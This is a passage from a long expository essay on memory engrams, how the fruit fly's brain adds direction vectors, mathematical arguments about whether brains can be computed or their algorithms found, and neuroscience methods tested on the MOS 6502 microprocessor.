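Together, these experiments show that an experience can leave a lasting change in particular cells, and that activating those cells can bring back behaviour the animal learned from that experience. The change can outlast the animal's ability to recall the experience. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that learned to fear a chamber at 17 days old and later forgot it, as mice of that age normally do. At 63 days old, they froze again when light activated the cells labelled in infancy.

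This change is specific to one experience, lasts for weeks while the animal does other things, and affects behaviour when something reactivates it. Epstein could still call it an orderly change instead of a memory, but most neuroscientists mean nothing more than a change with these properties when they say a brain stores a memory.

Triggering a memory does not show that anyone can read it. The researchers sent the same flashes to all the labelled cells, and the flashes carried no information about chamber B. The rest of the mouse's brain turned the flashes into fear, and the researchers knew which memory they had triggered only because they had watched the mouse acquire it.

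Reading a memory from a brain's structure is still a goal. In a journal club talk, Koene (2025) discussed a 2025 study of engram synapses, *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, in relation to the goal of the Memory Decoding Challenge, which is to work out a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses.

### What the trace looks like up close

That study shows why the challenge is hard. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. A week later they imaged the tissue with an electron microscope, in blocks with the volume of a cube about 0.048 millimetres wide. Each block contained about 200,000 synapses.

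Uytiepo and colleagues found that the labelled cells had no strong preference for connecting to each other rather than to their neighbours. The psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections might lead one to expect such a preference. Labelled and unlabelled cells also had almost the same number of synaptic sites, but the labelled cells had formed more multi-synaptic boutons, which are axon endings that each contact several receiving points at once. These extra contacts did not depend on whether the receiving cells had been active during learning. A search for a tightly connected group of cells would probably have missed the memory.

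In August 2026 a study of artificial hibernation gave these unusual endings more importance. Mice put into a state like hibernation lost more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus and the firing of their neurons fell by about 70%, but when tested afterwards their recall was as good as before, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026). Large synapses, which many neuroscientists had thought preserved memories, disappeared as readily as small ones. Synapses at multi-synaptic boutons tended to survive, and so did tight clusters of synapses between engram cells. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) claims only that this arrangement is associated with lasting memory.

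This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy a brain. If a memory survives the loss of half the synapses around it, a copy may not have to reproduce every synapse exactly. An electron microscope can also show which endings contact which cells, though not most of a synapse's chemistry. But Mackenzie (2026) reports in *How memories may survive hibernation* that the mice quickly regrew the lost connections, so an emulation might also need the brain's rules for repairing itself.

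*Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (Pouget, Morier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a simple memory has parts. The team separately labelled CA1 cells that were active at different moments while mice learned to fear something. The groups did not overlap, and cells from particular moments were enough on their own to trigger the fear.

### Gallistel's argument about numbers

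The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects both Epstein's view and the standard theory of memory. He thinks that brains compute in a demanding sense, so he doubts that they store memories in synapses. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that animals store quantities and later calculate with them. A desert ant, for example, can wander in search of food and then run straight home. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, and the ant has to combine both distances to find the direction. Its brain must store the running total in a form to which it can add the next stretch of the walk.

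A single synaptic weight seems badly suited to storing the length of a delay. Suppose a synapse grows stronger by 2 units each time a shock follows a tone after one second, and by 1 unit each time the delay is ten seconds. An increase of 4 units could then come from two short delays or four long ones, and no mechanism could recover the delay from that one number. Yet animals do learn how long the delay is, since they often respond at about the time the event is due. Gallistel therefore suspects that neurons store numbers in molecules inside the cell, much as cells store genetic information in DNA.

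*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence. The best experiments on Gallistel's side are on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. A Purkinje cell can learn to pause its firing after a set delay, even when experimenters stimulate its input fibres directly, so the cell itself seems to store the timing. Some insects remember things they learned before metamorphosis, even though metamorphosis breaks down much of their nervous system. Researchers have also passed simple memories from one sea slug to another, apparently by transferring RNA. But Mace and colleagues point out that these transfers involve only very simple memories, and that nobody has shown in detail how a neuron would write a number into a molecule and read it out again.

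Experiments differ on whether a memory can be recalled without strengthened synapses. Mace and colleagues cite work by Tomás Ryan and others in which a fear memory came back even though the synapses strengthened during learning had lost their extra strength. But according to Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells*, a Korean team reported in January 2026 that a mouse may have engram cells for a memory but fail to recall it if the synapses between those cells have not become strong enough.

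Gallistel's argument is also weaker against groups of synapses than against single ones. Suppose one synapse strengthens only after short delays and a second only after long ones. Two short delays leave them with strengths of 4 and 0, and four long delays leave them with 0 and 4, so the pair distinguishes two sequences that the single synapse could not. Artificial neural networks store a great deal of usable information across many weights, which shows that this kind of storage is possible but not that brains use it. Most neuroscientists in a recent survey thought that connections and synaptic strengths maintain long-term memories, but if Gallistel is right, a scan that recorded only those would miss the memories.

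### How a fly adds directions

The fruit fly provides a clear example of neurons holding quantities and calculating with them. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from neurons whose branches form a ring in the middle of the fly's brain. They held each fly under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that turned as the fly turned. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring like a compass needle as the fly turned. The patch still followed the fly's turns in the dark, though less accurately, so the activity was not just a response to what the fly saw.

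The patch can also misrepresent the fly's heading, since its position gradually drifts from the true direction in the dark. The fly uses the patch to steer. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a circuit that compares the heading with a second signal for the direction the fly is trying to go, and converts the difference into a steering signal. When they used light to activate the goal neurons at a chosen position in the circuit, the flies turned to walk in the corresponding direction.

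A fly doesn't always move the way it is facing, because it can sidestep or drift in the wind. In 2022, Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon, and a second team led by Jenny Lu, explained how a fly's brain works out its direction of travel. The heading signal passes to several rows of neurons, where the activity forms a wave. Each neuron in a row stands for a direction. The wave represents an arrow, with the position of its peak giving the arrow's direction and its height giving the arrow's length. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs suitable for flexible navigation and context-dependent action selection* explains why this shape is useful. Adding two such waves always produces another wave of the same kind, which represents the sum of the two arrows.

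Suppose a fly moves 3 units forwards for every 4 units to its right. Let x be the direction a neuron stands for, measured clockwise from where the fly is facing. One row of neurons carries the forward movement as 3 cos(x), and another carries the sideways movement as 4 cos(x − 90°). A third row receives both and adds them:

| Direction the neuron stands for | Forward wave | Sideways wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
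| 0° | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 53° | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 90° | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 180° | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 270° | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Negative numbers mean activity below the row's average. The sum peaks at about 53° with a height of 5, matching the direction and length of an arrow drawn 3 units forwards and 4 to the right. Since cos(x − 90°) equals sin(x), the sum is 3 cos(x) + 4 sin(x), or 5 × (0.6 cos(x) + 0.8 sin(x)). The cosine of 53° is about 0.6 and its sine is about 0.8, so this is about 5 cos(x − 53°). Each neuron in the third row only has to add its two inputs, with no trigonometry, and the place where the row is most active gives the arrow's direction.

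The same circuit converts the direction from the fly's point of view to the world's. If the fly faces 20° east of north, the heading signal shifts both waves by 20°, and the sum peaks at 73° east of north.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains why the real circuit uses four waves. These neurons can normally signal to the next row only when excited, so a wave cannot have a negative length, and the fly needs separate arrows for opposite directions. The paper also describes an exception, in which some of these neurons switch to a different kind of spike, carried by calcium, that turns their arrow by about 180°. A model that treated every neuron as a simple adding unit would leave out this switch.

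### Brette's critique of neural codes

Neuroscientists often say that the ring neurons "encode" the fly's heading. Brette argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2019 that this way of speaking misleads them. When they say that a neuron encodes the angle of a line, they have usually shown only that its firing varies with the angle, but firing also varies with other things, such as brightness. A neuron in the visual system might fire 20 times a second for a faint line at the angle it responds to most strongly, or for a bright line at a different angle. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can work out the angle from the firing. Outside the experiment the brightness varies, so the rest of the brain can't work out the angle from that neuron's firing alone.

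Similarly, Brette writes on his blog that the dots on a radar screen represent submarines to someone who knows what submarines are, but would just be dots to someone who had never seen anything else. He thinks brain activity represents things to the scientist watching from outside, and that people then assume without argument that it also represents them to the brain.

The journal published 27 commentaries with the article. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle defended the usual practice, arguing that scientists can legitimately divide a system into parts and ask what each part contributes. Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording thought that neuroscientists really want to know whether a neuron's activity carries the influence of a stimulus through to behaviour, and that most of their tools cannot show this. Mark Bickhard went further than Brette. He claimed that a code can only pass on a meaning that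 somebody already has, so no code could explain where meaning comes from. In his response, Brette compared the view of the brain he opposes to a bureaucracy in which one department sends documents for another to read.

His criticism applies well to studies that only record neurons, but less well to the fly. When Mussells Pires and colleagues changed the goal signal, the flies changed course, so other neurons in the fly do respond to that signal as a direction. Brette has also said that a brain runs an algorithm only if each intermediate value corresponds to some measurable activity, and each step corresponds to what the brain does to get from one measurement to the next. He doubts that this can be more than approximately true, or true in general. But the fly's circuit comes close, because the heights and positions of the waves are the intermediate values, and the connections between the rows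 carry out the shifting, scaling and adding.

These operations happen continuously, so Brette could still compare the circuit to Watt's governor. But the fly's circuit has separate parts whose states correspond to the terms of a sum, which the governor lacks, and the order of the operations is built into its wiring. It is reasonable to call this an algorithm, though it doesn't have discrete steps like those of long division.

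The fly also supports part of what Brette says, because the same place on the ring can stand for north in one fly and south-west in another. Researchers cannot tell from a recording of the active patch which way a fly thinks it is facing until they have compared the patch with that fly's surroundings.

### Cells that change their roles

A neural code that researchers work out may no longer hold a month later. *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* reports that the groups of hippocampal cells involved in one spatial memory overlap by only about 15% over 30 days. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues found similar changes in the parietal cortex of mice navigating a virtual maze. The mice performed as well as ever, but over several weeks many neurons became active at different points in the maze or stopped responding to it. Neuroscientists call this representational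 drift.

Nobody is sure why it happens. Uytiepo and colleagues list three possible explanations, which could all be true. A memory may belong to a large network whose cells take part partly by chance each time. The original cells may form connections with new ones after later experiences. Or the connections may stay where they are while their relative influence changes.

Drift counts against the idea that an engram is a fixed set of cells. But it doesn't invalidate the experiments with light, because cells labelled in infancy could still bring back a memory more than six weeks later. The original cells apparently stay linked to the memory even if the animal normally uses others. Also, not all patterns drift quickly. In the hibernation study, the mice kept both their memories and the activity of the hippocampal neurons associated with them.

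A model that copies a brain has to reproduce drift too, but an accurate model of how synapses change might do this without being designed to. Drift is a bigger problem for researchers trying to work out what the brain's cells do. They usually need many recordings to identify a cell's role, and the role may change before they finish.

### From a fly's compass to a human cortex

The fly's circuit is evidence for the extraction assumption. Researchers found out what one part of the fly's brain does, how it does it and which cells are responsible, and they can write the procedure down in one line. This work has also led to further discoveries. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) found that flies follow an odour trail along its edge, repeatedly leaving it and heading back, and that remembered directions seem to guide them.

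But the researchers had advantages they would not have in a human cortex. The fly's navigation centre has roughly 3,000 neurons, of types that geneticists can label and control in one fly after another, and a wiring diagram shows how the types connect. The neurons also sit in order of the directions they represent, so the current direction appears under a microscope as a moving patch of activity. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, differs from person to person, and rarely has its activity arranged in such a readable order.

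The layout may be the least serious of these problems. Mice also have cells that track head direction, but these are not arranged in a ring. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered a ring from recordings of such cells, using only information about which cells were active together. Statistical methods can therefore find this kind of order without using the anatomy, at least when the cells track something as simple as an angle.

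A deeper problem is that the researchers already knew the algorithm. Electrical engineers have added waves in this way since the 1890s, and theorists had proposed ring-shaped circuits for tracking direction long before Seelig and Jayaraman saw one. Engineers also don't need to study the fly to compute a robot's direction of travel. *Building an Egocentric-to-Allocentric Travelling Direction Transformation Model for Enhanced Navigation in Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses a different procedure from the fly's, adding the angle of the head to the angle of movement relative to the head.

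Kurzweil's 2005 plan needed neuroscientists to find algorithms that engineers did not have, such as the ones people use to understand a sentence or plan a week. Nobody knows which quantities to look for in these algorithms, so nobody could recognise them in a recording the way Lyu and Lu recognised the fly's calculation.

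## Mathematical arguments about computing a brain and finding its algorithms

A few scientists and philosophers argue that no computer could ever reproduce what a brain does. If they are right, nobody will run a copied brain in software, and Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates fail too, because no amount of computing power will match a brain. Other researchers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is computation, but they have proved theorems which they take to show that finding its algorithms would be hopelessly slow. Those theorems are mainly a problem for forecasts like Kurzweil's of 2005, which depend on somebody finding the algorithms.

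### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently rich set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human mathematicians escape this limit, so their thinking cannot consist of running a program.

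His later version uses programs that run forever. Suppose someone numbers all the programs that take a whole number as input, then writes a program A containing every method mathematicians have for showing that a program will never stop. A takes two numbers, k and n, and stops only if program k would run forever on input n. Running A with the same number for both inputs is a program with one input, so it is on the list, say at number 83. If A stopped when given 83 and 83, program 83 would run forever on input 83. But running program 83 on 83 just means running A on 83 and 83, so A would both stop and run forever. A therefore never stops when given 83 and 83, which means that program 83 runs forever on input 83. A mathematician can show this by the reasoning above, but A cannot, because it would have to stop to do so. Penrose concludes that neither A nor any other program contains all the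 mathematicians' methods.

The argument works only if mathematicians can know that A never makes a mistake. If A sometimes stopped when it shouldn't, program 83 might stop too, and the mathematician would be wrong about that program. A program that captured a mathematician's thinking would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check, and mathematicians make mistakes. Putnam raised this objection, and most logicians accept it. Turing had already said in 1947 that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

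Penrose's argument also requires a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. He expects a future theory joining quantum mechanics with gravity to describe it, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Nobody has found such a process. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows thinking to be computation in some sense, though not a kind that a Turing machine could carry out. So if such a process exists, it would rule out ordinary computers but not every possible artificial brain.

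### Nicolelis and the brain's own noise

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, has built some of the best-known brain-machine interfaces. Miles, in Noema Magazine, mentions the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paralysed man used to take the opening kick of the 2014 World Cup. Nicolelis expects people to absorb more and more machinery, but he doesn't think machines will replicate them. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) quotes him as calling the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and saying that no engineering can reproduce the brain.

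Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel made the case at length in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*. A review by Dantas describes Cicurel as a co-founder of the opposing Blue Brain project, which aimed to build a synthetic brain by reverse-engineering. In *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, Danaylov (2015) presents the book as a test of the common presumption that a computer must be able to simulate the brain because the brain is physical. According to the Nicolelis Lab, the book refutes this with arguments from mathematics, computing, neurobiology and evolution.

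A central premise is that brains are partly analog. Currents in bundles of nerve fibres produce electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and influence the neurons in turn. Cicurel and Nicolelis hold that a digital machine cannot capture this interaction because it can store only a limited number of digits. Unlimited precision does make a difference in principle, since a mathematical network can do things that no Turing machine can if one of its connection strengths has endless digits that follow no computable rule.

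But a brain can't use endless digits, because it is noisy. Suppose that a neuron's voltage ranges over 140 millivolts and that the random opening and closing of its channels shifts it by about 0.1 millivolts. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a program that stores the voltage this way is off by at most about 0.001 millivolts, roughly a hundredth of the noise. If some ability depended on differences that small, the noise would already have ruined it in the living brain. In 1998, the computer scientists Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved more generally that realistic noise removes an analog network's extra powers, so that it can do no more than a machine with a finite number of states.

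Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for an emulation allows for the same noise. A copy that meets it may choose soup when the original chooses salad, but the original might also have chosen soup if a few ion channels had opened at different times.

The reply is weaker for errors that a program makes in the same direction in every neuron. Independent noise mostly cancels out when a brain combines the signals of many neurons (averaging over 10,000 of them makes it about a hundred times smaller), but these shared errors don't. Engineers therefore have to keep shared errors well below the noise of a single cell, which takes better measurements and perhaps more computing power. That doesn't require infinite precision, so it doesn't support the claim that copying a brain is impossible. As for the fields, engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields on digital computers when they design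 antennas and motors.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and the biologist Stuart Kauffman offered a different argument in a 2022 article, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that living things constantly find new uses for what is around them. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door ajar or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody could list all its possible uses beforehand. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman infer that an algorithm cannot deal with such uses, and that AI in its present form will never reach general intelligence.

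In 2024 Jaeger and a different group of colleagues extended this to cognition as a whole. Before an animal can reason about a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant in a world that isn't already divided into problems. They trace this ability to the way organisms keep themselves alive, and argue that no set of formal rules can completely capture it.

Both articles depend on the premise that a program can deal only with possibilities someone has described for it. That is true of some programs, but programmers don't list the sentences a language model will produce, and a program that represents a screwdriver as long, thin and stiff can work out that it would hold a door open even if no one has listed that use. More fundamentally, a program that copied a brain would contain rules for ions and synapses and none for screwdrivers. If those rules were accurate, the simulated person would find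 new uses for things because the original does. To rule this out, Jaeger would have to show that something in living tissue follows no computable rule, and the impossibility of listing every use doesn't show that.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, attack this last reply. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no obtainable model can capture. Their opponents often appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reject this appeal. They are right that the principle needs its own defence, because the Church–Turing thesis is about what someone can work out by following a procedure, and Turing never claimed that it covered everything in nature.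 The case for a computable brain rests instead on the physics and chemistry of neurons, in which no one has yet shown anything to be uncomputable.

Their own argument relies on the world being open-ended and "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that statistics from the past never become a reliable guide to the future. This makes long-range prediction very hard. But people manage in the same world with a limited number of experiences and no accurate model of it. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but their programs can produce a year of realistic weather. If a brain can manage without predicting everything, a machine may be able to as well.

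### A box with thirty switches

The other group of arguments is about whether anyone could discover what a brain computes, even if it is computable. A sealed box with thirty switches and a lamp illustrates the difficulty. Each setting of the switches leaves the lamp on or off, and there are 2^30 settings, or 1,073,741,824. If the box could follow any rule, a person who had tried every setting but one still wouldn't know whether the last one lights the lamp, because one rule that fits all the earlier results turns it on and another leaves it off. Trying one setting a second would take 34 years. With forty switches it would take about 35,000 years, and a brain has far more inputs than that, since a human optic nerve alone has around a million fibres.

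Now suppose the experimenter knows that the lamp lights whenever at least a certain number of switches are on, no matter which ones. Only 32 rules are then possible, including the two in which the lamp always or never lights. A test with fifteen switches on eliminates half of them, and four more tests find the right one. The box still has a billion settings, but five tests are enough because the experimenter knows what form the rule takes.

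Someone allowed to open the box could copy its wiring without running any tests. The copy would behave identically at every setting, even if the person who made it never worked out the rule.

The example shows that researchers can infer the brain's algorithms from behaviour alone only if they have already narrowed down the possibilities, as Chapman did when he assumed that fielders rely on the ball's visible motion. It doesn't show that the algorithms are beyond discovery, because people are not arbitrary boxes and psychologists have never assumed that they are.

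### When perfect data are not enough

A person who had recorded every setting would still have to find a short rule that fits the records. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) prove theorems about this search in *How hard is cognitive science?* They imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and a system's behaviour in each. She wants a description, short enough to publish, of a function that fits the list or of an algorithm that computes such a function.

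Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For n = 100 observations, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the universe began. Rich and colleagues proved that Dr. Conjectura's problem is intractable for both functions and algorithms. If she puts no limit on the length of her description, no procedure can solve it in every case.

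The problem is still intractable even if her theory has to fit only half the data, or if the system has only a few internal states and follows simple rules. It is also intractable if she considers only theories built in her favourite framework, unless that framework is very weak.

Checking a theory is much easier than finding one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to a jigsaw puzzle. Assembling the pieces without a picture may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle is right. The fly's compass, which theorists had guessed at before anyone saw it, followed this pattern.

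The theorems are about the worst case. They show that no efficient procedure succeeds on every possible set of data for every reasonable language of description, but they don't establish how hard any particular system is to explain. They also assume that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nearly all computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Rich and colleagues advise scientists to use many different approaches and not to trust any fixed recipe for producing explanations.

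The result removes one reason for confidence in Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, though it is weaker evidence that the forecast will fail. His timetable relied partly on increasingly sharp brain scans, but these only supply better data, and Dr. Conjectura is stuck even with perfect data. Someone still has to think of the right theory, and nobody has found that theories improve on a regular schedule.

### The claim that nobody can learn human behaviour from data

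Several of the same researchers later applied this kind of mathematics to AI itself. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) introduces a second imaginary character, Dr. Ingenia. She can collect as many flawless examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program only has to choose humanly possible behaviour somewhat more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her task is intractable. They infer that a machine built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call today's systems decoys.

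Their proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to another problem that computer scientists have shown to be hard. In that problem, someone receives binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A learning method that always worked would solve this problem, because one could train it on some of the strings and check whether the result beat a coin toss on the rest. Since no efficient method can solve the problem in every case, no efficient learning method always works.

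Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between this proof and the conclusion. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof is about a method that works on any examples a fast program could generate, most of which look nothing like human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, though nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

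Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still goes through, and the conclusion becomes that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

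The networks succeeded because photographs have structure and their designers had built in suitable assumptions about it, such as that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Human behaviour is highly structured too. A record of chess moves, for instance, has to obey the rules of chess. To repair the proof, van Rooij would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its structure doesn't make it easier to learn. Guerzhoy considers one possible repair, finding a human activity that can't be learned. People can encipher messages with a secret random key, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result without the key. But this case is artificial, and an AI would not have to guess other people's secret keys to be as capable as they are.

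Children make the objection stronger. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, so they must also count a child's learning to behave like the surrounding adults as a computational process, and it succeeds within a few years. They could answer, with good reason, that evolution has prepared the child's brain for the task. But they would then be conceding that the right starting point can make the task feasible, and no one has proved that engineers cannot find one.

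Guerzhoy's reply has since come out in the journal that published the original proof, and the 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something extremely improbable happened on Earth. This does not quite answer van Rooij, who was writing about learning from examples of behaviour, which is not how evolution worked. Evolution also had billions of years, so its success is little guide to how soon engineers might match it. But the argument does count against the broader idea that making a mind is intractable by any method.

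Van Rooij and Guest still hold their position. Radboud University reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before they knew what caused the tides. They also warn against trying to automate cognitive science. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a language model as a theory of the mind, but not of a forecaster who cares only about the machine's performance, since sailors used the tables successfully to get into harbour.

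### Searching for circuits with the box open

Looking inside a system helps a great deal with copying it but less with explaining it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every connection and switch off any unit, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain. These researchers often search for a circuit, a small set of units responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard this search is for a basic kind of network in which signals pass through successive layers.

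One version of the problem is to find a set of units, or circuit, that is no larger than a given size and produces the same output as the whole network for a single input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but a network of 100 units has about 10^30 possible sets, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that no efficient method finds a suitable one in every case. The problem is still hard if the network has fewer layers or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on the inputs they tested but fails on others.

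More modest questions can be answered quickly. A researcher can start with the whole network and switch off units one at a time until the output changes. The units that were on just before the change are enough to produce the behaviour, and the last one switched off is essential to that set. For 100 units this takes at most 100 tests, though the set may include many units that do nothing useful. A researcher can also easily find units that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another. Neuroscientists do something similar when they look for cells that respond to a particular direction or place.

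Hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the version with a single input can be turned into the standard problem of whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. The worst cases of that problem are intractable, but existing programs solve many large examples quickly. Adolfi and colleagues also consider it possible that trained networks have some internal order that makes their circuits easier to find, but they say the experimental evidence so far is against it.

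An earlier paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), makes a similar argument about nervous systems. It proves that identifying the circuit behind a behaviour would remain intractable even with a complete connectome and no difficulty in recording from neurons or disturbing them, and that finding an approximate answer is hard as well. According to the paper, people usually blame slow progress on incomplete connectomes and these experimental difficulties. The proofs treat a brain as an abstract network that could be connected in any way, but real brains are more orderly, as the fly's compass shows.

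Engineers who only want to run a copied brain still have to work out the rules that its neurons and synapses follow, though they don't have to search for its circuits. Rich and colleagues' theorems also cover fitting a model to data, but the search for these rules is far smaller for one type of cell than for a whole mind. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations show that such a search can succeed, at least for a spike in the squid's giant nerve fibre, where the experimenters could put an electrode inside the cell and measure its currents directly.

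## A test of neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscientists' everyday methods to a simulated computer chip. Engineers understand the chip completely, whereas nobody knows the right answers for a brain, so the chip is a better place to check how well the methods work on a real system. Proofs that circuits are hard to find don't show this, because they concern the worst case.

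### The biologists and the radio

The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, whose school mathematics teacher had advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One group finds that the music stops without a long extendable metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that the radio can play without it but needs a graphite object. An engineer would have recognised both objects as aerials, but the two groups argue until somebody discovers a switch that selects between them.

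This work might help the biologists replace a part that had visibly burnt, but not repair a radio whose parts were out of tune. Lazebnik thought engineers would do better because they have a standard, quantitative notation for circuits. Some colleagues told him that cells were too complex for engineers' methods. He replied that a method that works badly on a simple system will probably not work better on a complex one, and Jonas and Kording's test relies on the same reasoning.

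Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, moved the story to a desktop computer. In his version, neuroscientists compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers. They learn to diagnose the fault from patterns of activity without learning how a computer works. Brown says the moral is that neuroscientists need a shared theory of how the brain's parts work together, not that the brain is a computer.

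### The chip and its three behaviours

The MOS 6502 dates from 1975, and it or a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Engineers can explain the adding circuit in terms of one-bit adders, those in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead towards this kind of description.

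The Visual6502 team had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this map is accurate enough to run the original games, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings show only how they start up. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike so that they could use methods designed for neurons.

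### What each method found

They first examined the chip's wiring. An algorithm that groups neurons by their connections had sorted the transistors in one region into several types, including one that stores digital values in step with the chip's clock and one that controls how three registers exchange data. These patterns are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip runs a program.

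Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, a relationship between how often a transistor switches on and something in the outside world. They found a few transistors that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but they knew that none of the five examples they present has any direct connection with brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. A neuroscientist who saw the same tuning in a neuron might say that the neuron encodes brightness. The result supports Brette's complaint that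 neuroscientists read too much into such relationships.

The activity of most pairs of transistors was almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated 64 transistors as independent predicted very poorly how often many of them switched on together. Neuroscientists have seen the same combination in brains and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, it arose from very simple interactions.

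Averaging the activity within each region of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner does, revealed rhythms that differed between regions and whose mixture of frequencies resembled the brain's. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's work, and an observer can learn little from them about how information moves through it.

Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to estimate which regions influence which. This method checks whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly indicated that two parts of the instruction decoder, which work independently, communicate during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

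Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced recordings of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. However, they could identify these only by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purposes they already knew.

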